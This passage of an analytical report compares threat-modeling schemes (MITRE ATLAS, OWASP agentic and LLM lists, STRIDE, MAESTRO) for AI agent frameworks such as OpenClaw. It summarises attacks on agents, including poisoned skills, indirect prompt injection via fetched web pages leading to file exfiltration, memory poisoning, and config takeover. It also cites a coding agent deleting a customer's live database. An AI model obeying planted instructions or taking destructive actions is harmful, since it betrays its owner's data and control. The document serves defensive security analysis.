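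| AML.CS0049 | 26 January | A poisoned skill running code on a user's system | Skills could direct the agent to misuse its own powers |
| AML.CS0050 | 1 February | Control of the host computer after one click on a link | A web page could send forged requests to the local gateway and change its settings |
| AML.CS0051 | 3 February | A web page turning the agent into a lasting remote-controlled implant | The model accepted imitations of OpenClaw's control markers |

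Only the one-click attack exploited a conventional software vulnerability, which has its own CVE number. In the other cases, the attackers mostly used OpenClaw's features as designed. MITRE concluded that the most dangerous attacks on such platforms may be abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy, not low-level bugs alone. A catalog of techniques is therefore useful alongside an advisory database, because advisories don't cover features that work as intended.

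MITRE then combined the four sequences into an attack graph, a diagram whose points are techniques and whose paths are routes through the system. Techniques shared by several attacks appear as junctions. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of an agent's tools, and changes to an agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these "chokepoint techniques" because a defence at a junction blocks every path through it.

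A table in the report pairs each technique with a weakness in OpenClaw, a maturity label and suggested mitigations. For exfiltration through an agent's tools, the suggested mitigations are human approval, guardrails on the model, and limits on tool use when the prompt contains untrusted data. For context poisoning, the weakness is that OpenClaw stores web pages, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry. The table also has a row on a compromised upstream model, which played no part in any of the four attacks.

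MITRE overstates its findings when it reports discovering seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". At least three techniques in the table (AI Agent Context Poisoning, Modify AI Agent Configuration and Credentials from AI Agent Configuration) had been in ATLAS since autumn 2025, before OpenClaw's first release. MITRE also states that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or realized elsewhere, which seems inconsistent with "unique". Some may have been new to ATLAS, but only the weaknesses listed beside them are specific to OpenClaw.

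Three rows have no mitigation, only the words "Still Under Investigation":

- User Execution: Malicious Link
- Escape to Host
- Modify AI Agent Configuration

These three rows trace the one-click attack almost step by step. The victim clicks a link, the attacker changes the agent's settings, and commands then run outside the container. A patch could fix this flaw, but MITRE did not yet have a general measure to recommend to other frameworks with the same design. OpenClaw later fixed a related problem by letting agents change only a narrow set of their own settings, which suggests what such a measure could look like.

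### What the four cases show about attackers

Researchers carried out all four attacks and showed that the techniques work against real software, which is what "Demonstrated" means. The cases don't show how often criminals use these techniques, or whether they would choose them. Researchers tend to look for attacks that are new and make a clear point, while criminals need attacks that are profitable and repeatable. All four cases also fall within ten days, just as OpenClaw was becoming famous, so they partly reflect what researchers were focused on at the time.

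This weakens the claim in Sundar's title that these are the "likeliest" techniques. MITRE treats maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood" and suggests prioritising the techniques that recur most often. With four cases, a technique may recur only because several researchers were interested in prompt injection at the same time. The graph is better evidence of where a defence would block several known paths than of which path an attacker will take.

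The poisoned skill has the strongest support from real attacks. The ClawHavoc publishers used the same marketplace, and malicious skills kept appearing there long after MITRE's report. Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, reported another count in November, which may overlap with earlier ones.

The researchers hid a prompt in their skill so that the agent would do the damage, whereas the criminals who published the ClawHavoc skills misled the users instead. In ATLAS terms, both attacks begin with a compromise of the AI software supply chain, but the researchers' attack then relies on prompt injection, while ClawHavoc relies on a person's mistake. A project that prepared only for the researchers' attack might train the model to ignore hidden instructions, but its users would still install the malware.

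MITRE's report describes no criminal attack in the other three cases. The exposed interfaces come closest, because they belonged to real owners and a researcher could reach real credentials through them.

*SoK: PIAtlas* analyses a wider set of thirteen publicly disclosed prompt-injection incidents from 2024 to 2026 and finds a plainly worded instruction in every one, which suggests that attackers often don't need anything elaborate. In many of the incidents, the attacker relied on how the instruction was delivered, such as in a comment that a human reviewer couldn't see on the page. The set is small and biased toward systems connected to tools, but it supports recording the route of an attack, as ATLAS does, as well as the wording of the malicious text.

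### How OpenClaw maps 22 threats to nine identifiers

An appendix to OpenClaw's registry assigns each of the 22 threats to one of nine ATLAS identifiers. Some matches are good. The maintainers file malicious skills under AI software in the supply chain, the same entry MITRE uses for skills, and they assign direct and indirect prompt injection to separate sub-techniques. Other matches are poor, even though ATLAS has closer techniques for most of those threats.

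| Threat in the registry | OpenClaw's match | Closer technique in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized command execution | Erode AI Model Integrity | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Tampering with configuration | Supply Chain: Data | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| Credential harvesting | Collection | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
| Sending data out through web requests | Collection | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
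| Interception of a pairing code | AI Model Inference API Access | None specific to agents |

The ATLAS entry Erode AI Model Integrity is about making a model perform worse. An attacker who gets OpenClaw to run a command harms the computer but leaves the model unchanged. The same entry also covers a threat for which the maintainers recommend limiting requests per sender. That limit protects the service from overload but does not protect the model's integrity.

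"Collection" is a tactic, not a technique. The registry's list of headings correctly gives it as AML.TA0009, but the appendix gives it as AML.T0009, without the "A". Three threats therefore point to an attacker's general aim, not a method.

Pairing codes admit a new contact or device to the gateway. Someone who intercepts one gains access to OpenClaw, but the model's API is a separate system with its own credentials, usually run by another company. Interception would be a threat even in a chat program without AI. MITRE intends ATLAS and ATT&CK to complement each other, so the maintainers could cite ATT&CK here or leave the field empty, which would at least be accurate. The registry currently lists model API access for five threats, nearly a quarter of the total.

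All four of the closer techniques in the table were already in ATLAS 5.0.0, which came out before OpenClaw's first release, so the maintainers could have used them. They may have worked from an older copy of ATLAS or relied on memory, but a reader can't tell because the registry doesn't identify the ATLAS release it uses.

### What a poor match costs

Suppose a company's security officer is deciding whether staff may use OpenClaw. She reads the entry on tampering with configuration and follows its reference to Supply Chain: Data. The material there is about corrupted data, so she might reasonably conclude that the problem belongs to whoever trained the model. A reference to Modify AI Agent Configuration would have led her to a technique that researchers had used against OpenClaw itself, and for which MITRE had no mitigation to recommend in February. She would then have known to ask what OpenClaw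 does on its own, and found that verifying configuration files is still only a recommendation.

The damage is greater when someone searches many registries at once. A company looking for every program exposed to AI Agent Tool Invocation would not find OpenClaw, although running tools is most of what OpenClaw does, so OpenClaw would appear not to carry that risk. A search for attacks that degrade models would return OpenClaw's entry on command execution, suggesting coverage that the registry doesn't have.

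A wrong ATLAS number doesn't make an entry's description, mitigations or residual risk any less accurate, so it matters little to an owner who reads only the registry. But it misleads people who use the numbers as intended, to connect one project's threats with attacks and defences recorded elsewhere. The maintainers could correct the worst matches by editing a few rows.

### How reliably people and programs assign techniques

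Others find this hard too, not just OpenClaw's maintainers. Most of the evidence comes from ATT&CK, which has the same structure as ATLAS but about four times as many techniques and sub-techniques. The difficulties people have with ATT&CK are therefore more likely to apply to ATLAS than the exact error rates are.

In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), analysts matched attacks in written reports to ATT&CK by hand, which the paper calls the most challenging part of building the dataset. They chose the tactic first, then the most specific technique or sub-technique the report supported. If the evidence for a sub-technique was too thin, they used its parent technique. OpenClaw's three "Collection" threats look as if whoever mapped them stopped after choosing the tactic.

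The catalogs themselves cause some of the difficulty. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) notes that one technique can serve several tactics and that closely related techniques often use the same basic operations. An agent that reads a settings file could be discovering its tools, stealing a password or carrying out its assigned task. Someone writing a registry entry has an advantage over someone reading logs, because the writer decides what the imagined attacker wants. Even so, MITRE's own OpenClaw table attributes three separate techniques to the same weakness, that outside content can inject instructions.

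Automatic matching has not removed the problem. Leo and colleagues tested it in ThreatForest, their system for generating threats from source code. An encoder model turns each attack step and each technique description into a list of numbers. The program then compares the step's list, a, with each technique's list, b, by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a||b|), which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The technique with the highest score becomes the leading candidate.

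A panel of language models judged only 29% of these matches defensible, even though the encoder was built for security text. General-purpose encoders did worse at recovering techniques already known to be correct. The likely reason is that similar wording doesn't reliably indicate what an attacker is doing. Two descriptions can share most of their words but differ in the one detail that separates the techniques.

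When Leo and colleagues instead gave the whole task to a language model in a single call, the share of defensible matches rose to 63%. At that rate, about eight of OpenClaw's 22 matches would still be indefensible. They also trained a second model to reorder the encoder's candidates, which raised the F1 score, a measure that balances wrong matches against missed ones, from 0.36 to 0.51.

The judges in this study agreed well beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement, but they were language models too, and models can make the same mistakes. The task was also harder than matching a real incident, because another model had invented the attack steps. Leo and colleagues used ATT&CK and similar catalogs, so their figures are a warning for ATLAS users but don't measure how those users perform.

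Models can label attacks much more consistently when the categories are clearer. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Claude Opus 5.5 sorted prompt injections by how their text was constructed. On a sample of 300, its labels matched a human's with an F1 of 0.97 for six broad classes and 0.92 for 34 techniques. The human labels came from the paper's first author, who knew the scheme well, and no second person checked them. The scores also measure something different from ThreatForest's.

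Still, the design of the scheme probably helped. Its categories all describe how the text works on the model, and written rules settle borderline cases. ATLAS classifies attacks in several ways, including by how they arrive, what the attacker wants and which part of the system they target, so more than one entry can be right. The PIAtlas labeler also had to quote the words that justified each label. A registry could adapt that rule by adding a one-line reason to every match. OpenClaw's appendix has no place for reasons, and the maintainers would have struggled to justify filing command execution under the erosion of a model.

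Allowing several techniques per threat would also help. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) uses a method from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense that gives each vulnerability three slots: the technique that exploits it, the primary impact, and any secondary impact that follows. For OpenClaw's one-click attack, these could be the malicious link, the changed configuration and the escape to the host. OpenClaw's appendix allows only one technique per threat, so the maintainers have to choose between describing how the attacker gets in and describing the result. For unauthorized command execution, they chose to describe the result, but the technique they picked describes a different result.

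The paper also explains that a registry should name the catalog release it uses because MITRE adds, retires and replaces techniques, so old and new identifiers can't be compared until someone converts them to one version. This matters more for ATLAS than for its parent catalog, ATT&CK. ATT&CK's October 2026 release, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 706 enterprise techniques and sub-techniques, only nine more than version 19.1. ATLAS started with 112 and gained about 58 in less than a year.

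## Using the OWASP lists of agent risks

ATLAS has about 170 techniques and sub-techniques, more than most volunteers will read before they add an entry to a registry. OWASP's lists each have only ten broad risks, so that a developer or manager knows where to begin. In 2026 OWASP compared its experts' votes with a record of incidents, and the two differed on prompt injection, which the experts had ranked first.

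### A long taxonomy and a short list

OWASP began publishing on agents in February 2025 with a taxonomy, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*. Its first version described 15 numbered threats and suggested defences against them. On 9 December 2025 OWASP followed it with the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), also announces version 1.1 of the taxonomy, revised to match the new list.

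An analyst can use the taxonomy to work through a design threat by threat, while the Top 10 is a selection for people with less time. The taxonomy lists "repudiation and untraceability", where nobody can reconstruct what an agent did, as a numbered threat. The Top 10 has no separate entry for it, so a project that relied on that list alone could forget to check its logs.

OWASP also maintains an older Top 10 for LLM Applications, which are programs built on large language models. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security-testing vendor Invicti, the 2026 edition is the first to draw a boundary between the two lists. The LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. OpenClaw fits both descriptions, so its maintainers would need both lists.

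### The ten entries and the events behind them

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) defines each of the ten risks in one line, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an example for six of them. They don't say which examples were attacks and which were demonstrations, but the origin of each example is public.

| Entry | Meaning | Example in the launch post | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
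| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak: a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data | Demonstration |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | Amazon Q: an outsider planted destructive instructions in Amazon's coding assistant | Attack |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent leaks, reuses or expands the access it inherited | None | – |
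| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Compromised tools, plugins or prompts change the agent's behaviour or expose data | GitHub MCP: text in a public issue led an agent to reveal private code | Demonstration |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code without isolation or review | AutoGPT: outside text led an early agent to run an attacker's code | Demonstration |
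| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted memory or reference material affects later behaviour | Gemini: a document planted false memories in Google's assistant | Demonstration |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from one another | None | – |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | An error in one agent spreads through connected agents | None | – |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions or reveal secrets because they trust the agent | None | – |
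| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent does harm while appearing legitimate | Replit: a coding agent deleted a customer's live database | Accident |

The six examples that Sotiropoulos and colleagues give only partly support their claim that these risks are not theoretical but "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters." Four are demonstrations by researchers, so, like MITRE's OpenClaw cases, they don't show that criminals use these attacks. In the only real attack, the planted instructions reached users of Amazon Q, but Amazon reported no damage to customers. Replit's agent caused the clearest harm to a user, without an attacker. TechRepublic nevertheless reported that OWASP built the list from real incidents.

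The examples also show how loosely the entries fit. OWASP files the attack on Amazon Q under tool misuse, although it came through a tampered release, which is a supply-chain compromise. It files the GitHub case under supply chain, although every component was genuine and the attacker only planted text. OWASP's LLM list includes that kind of attack under prompt injection. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, reproduces part of that entry. The entry describes text in an issue tracker that makes a model copy out repositories with its user's credentials, and it cites Invariant Labs, the company behind the GitHub demonstration. Two maintainers who both follow OWASP could therefore file the same threat in different places.

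OWASP has since matched newer events to both lists. Claw Times reports that a round-up in April 2026 covered eight incidents from the first hundred days of the year. In one of them, attackers used Claude to automate reconnaissance and write exploits against Mexican government agencies. Because the model was the attackers' tool, the agencies could not have stopped the attack by securing any agents of their own. An event can therefore match an entry even when the entry's mitigations would not have helped the victim.

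### Who wrote the agentic list, and what decided its order

Volunteers wrote a draft, and OWASP opened it to public comment. Sotiropoulos and colleagues count hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments, while TechRepublic reports more than 100 security researchers. A review board then advised on the text. Its members came from the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft's AI red team, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and several other organisations.

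This process gives good reason to think the ten risks are real and the descriptions make sense to specialists, but little reason to trust the order. The launch post describes drafting and review but no vote, score or rule that put goal hijacking first and rogue agents last. A project that rates its ASI01 threats above its ASI06 threats because of the numbers would be relying on a ranking that OWASP has not explained.

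Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, sat on the review board, and Zenity also supplied many of the agent techniques in ATLAS. When a risk appears in both catalogs, the agreement may partly reflect the same people's views, so it is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups.

### Least agency

OWASP introduced the principle of least agency with its agentic list. Aikido, a software security company, explains it as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The principle extends least privilege, the older rule that a program should have no more access than its work requires, by also limiting what an agent may do without asking.

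According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's LLM list gives three causes of excessive agency: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. An agent that summarises email has too much functionality if it can send messages as well as read them, too many permissions if its credentials also open a folder of invoices, and too much autonomy if it can send messages without its owner's approval. If a stranger emails it instructions to forward the invoices, fixing any one of these problems could prevent the theft.

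The principle of least agency is easier to apply to Apache Magpie than to OpenClaw. A Magpie skill has a defined job, so its maintainers can list the powers that job requires. OpenClaw is a general assistant, so nobody can list the minimum powers it needs until its owner asks for something. By default, it runs commands on the host without approval, which is close to the opposite of the principle. To follow it, OpenClaw would have to grant powers task by task and lose some of the convenience its developers chose.

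Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, summarises the limits recommended by Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list: read-only tools in place of general connectors, requests made under the user's own restricted identity, a policy check between the model and everything downstream, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. She notes that Wilson works for Exabeam, a security company. His advice doesn't depend on a product, however, and Magpie already uses two of these measures in its enforcement layer and its approval step.

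Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the whole approach. He told the security company ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency — pointed at the right thing." He argues that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can inspect and approve it in advance. He would rather have systems that quickly detect their own failures, find the cause and repair themselves, and he thinks tight limits would prevent this.

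Maccherone is right that reviewers can't approve every possible action beforehand, but they don't have to, because a limit on credentials applies to every action an agent attempts. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. Quick feedback also comes too late once an email has been sent or a secret made public. A system could let an agent search widely for faults and still restrict what it can change, which would preserve most of what Maccherone wants.

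### How OWASP combined votes with incidents in 2026

OWASP dates the newest Top 10 for LLM Applications 3 August 2026. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgment. ReversingLabs reports that for this edition the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, assigned 6,639 of the records to a risk, and the rest had too little detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

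The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data could not override the judgment of hundreds of people. Invicti describes where the vote and the data agreed and disagreed.

| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Agrees with the record | Agrees with the vote | 2 | 2 |
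| Excessive agency | High | High | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

Some second-hand reports rank prompt injection about twelfth by incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's account of OWASP's document places it outside the top ten without giving an exact rank.

The weights alone don't explain why prompt injection came first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, each risk's score would be 0.75v + 0.25d, where v is its rank in the vote and d its rank in the incident record, and the lowest score would win. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure would lead the list with a score of 2 if both sources ranked it second. OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, such as shares of the vote, or made an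 exception for prompt injection. ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final place, which makes an exception less likely.

OWASP (2026) calls its records "real-world" incidents, but a vulnerability database mostly contains flaws that researchers found and reported, often before anyone exploited them. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories for OpenClaw alone, a number equal to about 7% of the records OWASP sorted. A collection built from such databases partly reflects which programs researchers chose to examine.

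### Do good defences explain the low count?

OWASP kept prompt injection first on its list because of what it calls the "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." By this reasoning, the number of publicly recorded exploits understates the danger because companies are spending substantial money to defend against injection.

That could be true, but a low count could have other causes. Attackers may have easier methods, such as misleading human users, as the ClawHavoc publishers did. The databases may also miss prompt injection because projects such as OpenClaw don't accept it alone as a vulnerability, so reports of it never become advisories.

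How incidents are sorted could also lower the count. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in OWASP's document that divides the ten risks into entry points, amplifiers and final impacts. A single attack can pass through all three. If a planted instruction causes a leak of customer data, a classifier could reasonably file the event under prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure. Incident reports usually describe the damage more fully than the cause, which would favour the second label.

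Several kinds of data could separate these explanations.

| Data | What would support OWASP | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that companies and model providers blocked | Many serious attempts and few successes | Few serious attempts |
| Incidents in similar systems with strong and weak defences | Far more in the weakly defended systems | Similar rates in both |
| Incidents per deployed system, year by year | A fall as defences spread | A rate that was always low |
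| The same 6,639 records, sorted by how each attack began | Prompt injection stays rare | Prompt injection becomes common |

Nobody seems to have published the first of these for a whole industry. There is some indirect evidence on the others, and it doesn't favour OWASP. OpenClaw was a popular framework with weak defences in early 2026, so the defence effect predicts a wave of criminal prompt injection there. Researchers demonstrated such attacks, but the largest criminal campaign relied on ordinary deception. There is also no obvious early peak for defences to have reduced, since Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when OWASP made its first list. But few companies had deployed these systems then, so only a rate per system could settle the question.

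Wilson's view of the defences is harder to reconcile with the argument. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June. If Wilson is right, protection would have to come from limits on what a manipulated agent can do. But excessive agency rose to third place partly because recorded incidents caused damage where those limits were missing. Well-run companies may have both kinds of defence, but the many others should still be having incidents.

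OWASP also discounts the record only when it suggests a lower risk. It concluded that the record was misleading when it showed few prompt injections, but that practitioners had underestimated the risk of misinformation when it showed many cases. Both conclusions may be correct, but if a low count means good defences and a high count means danger, no count could move prompt injection from first place. OWASP could make the claim testable by stating before the next edition what result would lower prompt injection's ranking.

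A better argument for keeping prompt injection first is that it is a way into most of the other harms on the list, no patch removes it, and attackers who adapt to a defence usually get through. This argument doesn't depend on incident counts, so a project can accept the ranking and still reject Invicti's inference from the low count that "the defenses are working." That inference gives false assurance, because the count would also be low if the defences were poor but attackers were busy elsewhere, or if the databases were missing most of the attacks.

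### What a top-ten list can do for a registry

A top-ten list works best as a prompt for people who are new to the subject. A maintainer can go through the ten agentic entries in an afternoon and check whether each could happen in their software and where the registry covers it. For a framework with several cooperating agents, ASI07 and ASI08 might reveal threats that nobody had considered. The lists also give buyers, developers and managers common names for the risks. Invicti reports that, since the 2026 edition, the LLM list has included an appendix that links each entry to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and states which version of each it used.

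The OWASP list has only ten places, so a risk can drop off it without becoming less dangerous. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in 2026, although OWASP had widened the category's scope. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it dropped "because everything above it got more urgent." A more urgent risk could push it off the list next year. For OpenClaw, which passes a model's output to a command line, it may already deserve a much higher place than tenth.

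An entry's rank is also a poor guide to what a project should fix first. Eric reads OWASP's diagram as advice to start from the impacts, by deciding which harm the system could least tolerate and then blocking the routes that lead to it. For Magpie, that harm is the early release of an unpublished vulnerability. None of the ten agentic entries is about information that must stay secret until a certain date, so a maintainer who only worked down the list would miss the boundary that matters most to the project.

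Eric also sorted the LLM list by where a defence has to act. Six of the ten entries can be addressed while the system handles a request, by restricting access and checking output, but the other four need defences elsewhere. Supply-chain compromise and data poisoning can enter earlier, when someone installs a component or loads data. Unbounded consumption and misinformation affect budgets and people's trust, so they need spending limits and independent checks of the model's output.

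A top-ten list also leaves out ordinary software flaws because other OWASP lists cover them. The one-click attack on OpenClaw relied on forged web requests, which were a problem long before language models. Each entry has to apply to thousands of products, so only the project can specify which component is exposed, what protects it and how much risk remains. A registry that cites all ten entries therefore shows which subjects the project considered, but not how well it handles them.

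As with ATLAS, a reference needs the edition, because OWASP reuses the numbers. LLM05 meant improper output handling in the 2025 edition and means data and model poisoning in the 2026 edition. LLM06 changed from excessive agency to unbounded consumption, so someone following a registry entry marked only "LLM06" could find advice about an agent's running costs when they need advice about its powers. Eric found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest after the 2026 edition was available.

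## Choosing a scheme: one feature analysed three ways

STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP agentic list overlap, and a project that adopts all three can spend much of its time translating between them. This section applies each one to the same feature to show what a maintainer gets from it. In this feature, which most agent frameworks have, the agent fetches a web page for its owner and can also send messages and run commands in the same session.

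### The feature and its threats

Suppose an owner asks the agent to read a page about a software error and fix the problem. If a stranger has planted an instruction in the page, the model may follow it by sending the owner's files to an outside address or running a command the stranger chose.

OpenClaw lists data theft by this route as an attack chain in its registry, but its block on internal network addresses doesn't prevent the theft, because an attacker's server normally has a public address. A list of permitted sites would stop most such thefts, but so far the maintainers have only recommended one.

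The table sets out what can go wrong with the feature and where each threat belongs in the three schemes.

| What can go wrong | STRIDE | ATLAS | OWASP agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows an instruction planted in the page | No single category | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| The agent sends private files to the attacker | Information disclosure | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
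| The agent runs the attacker's command | Elevation of privilege | AI Agent Tool Invocation | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution |
| The instruction stays in memory and takes effect later | Tampering | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning |
| The agent writes to a contact in the owner's name | Spoofing | Impersonation | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| The page sets off an endless series of requests | Denial of service | Cost Harvesting | No entry of its own |
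| Nobody can tell whether the owner or the page caused an action | Repudiation | None | No entry of its own |
| The owner approves a harmful command because the agent's explanation sounds right | No clear category | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| The page is harmless, but the agent deletes the wrong files | Tampering, if the analyst counts accidents | None | ASI02 or ASI10 Rogue Agents |

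### What each scheme brings up and what it misses

Each of STRIDE's six categories leads to one row of the table. Repudiation is the most useful here because neither of the other schemes has an entry for it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, reports the same gap in OWASP's LLM list, ATLAS and a taxonomy from Cisco. The gap matters because an owner who can't tell which page caused a theft doesn't know what to block.

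STRIDE is weakest on the first row. A planted instruction can fit several of its categories, but none of the category names would lead an analyst to look for one. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a company's system that uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. The STRIDE-based method didn't identify prompt injection, although email is an obvious route for it. The other two methods, which focus on attacks on AI, identified it for all four processes examined.

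*TRACE* (2026) points to a related weakness in STRIDE, whose categories don't cover who the actor is or whether anyone authorised the action. For an agent, that can be the only difference between normal use and an attack, because a command that is legitimate when the owner requests it is hostile when it comes from the page.

ATLAS has the most precise descriptions of what an attacker does, and its entries link to case studies and mitigations. It doesn't cover the mistake in the last row, which involves no attacker. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 publicly disclosed failures and weaknesses of AI agents and similar systems. Of these, 92 involved no adversary, and 87 of those caused actual harm. The registry includes only what people chose to publish, so these numbers aren't failure rates.

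The OWASP list is the best of the three schemes for remembering that the owner might approve a harmful command. An analyst whose diagram treats approval as a protection could easily overlook that the attacker can influence the person giving it. The list's entries are broad, however. ASI02 covers both the theft of files and their accidental deletion, which need different defences, such as limits on where the agent can send data for theft and backups for deletion.

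*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found the same problem with OWASP's LLM list. Among five documented attacks, some that shared a label needed entirely different defences. The survey used its own layered scheme to decide which defences each attack needed, so the finding is partly an argument for that scheme.

ASI06 and AI Agent Context Poisoning are labels from different schemes for almost the same threat, so a maintainer who has analysed one gains little from analysing the other. ASI01 overlaps with indirect prompt injection but also covers instructions that an attacker sends directly. Names vary even within a single research field. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to the protocol that connects agents to outside tools, notes that researchers have used both "Name Collision" and "Shadowing Attack" for similar ideas.

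### A method, a record and a ranking

Most of these gaps exist because the schemes are different kinds of tools. STRIDE is a method for generating threats from a diagram, ATLAS is a record of how attackers behave, and the OWASP list is a ranking meant to direct attention. STRIDE's lack of a technique called prompt injection and the OWASP list's limit of ten entries are therefore not serious faults.

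The labels also differ as evidence. An analyst can put any imagined threat into a STRIDE category, so the category is no evidence that the threat is real. ATLAS marks a technique "Realized" if an attacker has used it somewhere. An OWASP number means a group of specialists thought the subject deserved attention. Only the ATLAS match gives information about what attackers have done, so a registry entry with all three labels may look better supported than it is.

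For the web-fetch feature, a maintainer could start with STRIDE and consider what attacks might be possible when the page's text reaches the runtime. They could then use ATLAS to see how others have carried out those attacks and which mitigations MITRE pairs with them. Finally, they could check the OWASP list for subjects they had missed. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a tool that divides the work in a similar way. Its designers think STRIDE fits poorly with attacks on a model's reasoning, but they still sort 38 threats into its six categories.

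### MAESTRO as a fourth view of OpenClaw

MAESTRO is a threat-modeling framework for AI agents, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Analysts divide a system into seven layers, look for threats in each one, and then look for attacks that cross layers. Huang, who introduced the framework, applied it to OpenClaw in February 2026 and listed 39 threats, compared with 22 in the project's own registry.

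| Layer | Threats | Example from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | 5 | Chat messages written to manipulate the model |
| 2. Data operations | 6 | Passwords and tokens stored without encryption |
| 3. Agent frameworks | 6 | Commands that escape from the container |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | 6 | A gateway open to the network without a login |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | 5 | An attacker who edits the logs |
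| 6. Security and compliance | 6 | A setting that lets anyone message the agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | 5 | Malicious plugins |

The main gain is in layers 4 to 6, which cover how people install, configure and monitor the software. Most of the 17 threats there have no close counterpart in OpenClaw's registry. For example, the registry covers attackers who scan for targets, while Huang describes the settings that leave a gateway open to them and rates that threat Critical. Such settings were the main cause of the first OpenClaw attack that MITRE wrote up. OpenClaw's policy puts reports of exposed gateways out of scope, which makes it more important to warn owners about them elsewhere.

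Two layer 5 entries describe missing safeguards rather than threats. OpenClaw does not detect unusual behaviour and has no regular safety evaluation. Both gaps are relevant to Shostack's fourth question, "Did we do a good job?"

However, none of the 39 threats is an instruction hidden in a fetched web page. Huang covers crafted chat messages and uploaded files but omits this one, which is the central threat to the web-fetch feature. OpenClaw's shorter list includes it and rates it High. A likely reason for the omission is that the layers sort components by role, while a planted instruction moves between them. It arrives through a tool, reaches the model and may then be stored in memory. An analyst who follows the data is more likely to notice it.

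The longer list also includes some threats more than once. Malicious extensions appear as skill code injection in layer 2 and as malicious plugins in layer 7, both rated Critical. They appear again as poisoning of the ClawHub registry, which is rated only Medium even though the ClawHavoc publishers used that route. OpenClaw has one entry for malicious skills and rates it Critical.

*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) argues that STRIDE is inadequate for agents and uses MAESTRO instead. The paper demonstrates two attacks on a purpose-built agent that monitors a computer network. One overloaded the agent with replayed traffic, and the other altered a log file that the agent used as memory. STRIDE has a category for each, denial of service and tampering, so the demonstrations don't support the claim that it is inadequate. The paper also applies MAESTRO's labels inconsistently,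 since its summary of threats uses layers such as "Perception" and "Reasoning" that aren't among the framework's seven.

### A study that scored 16 frameworks

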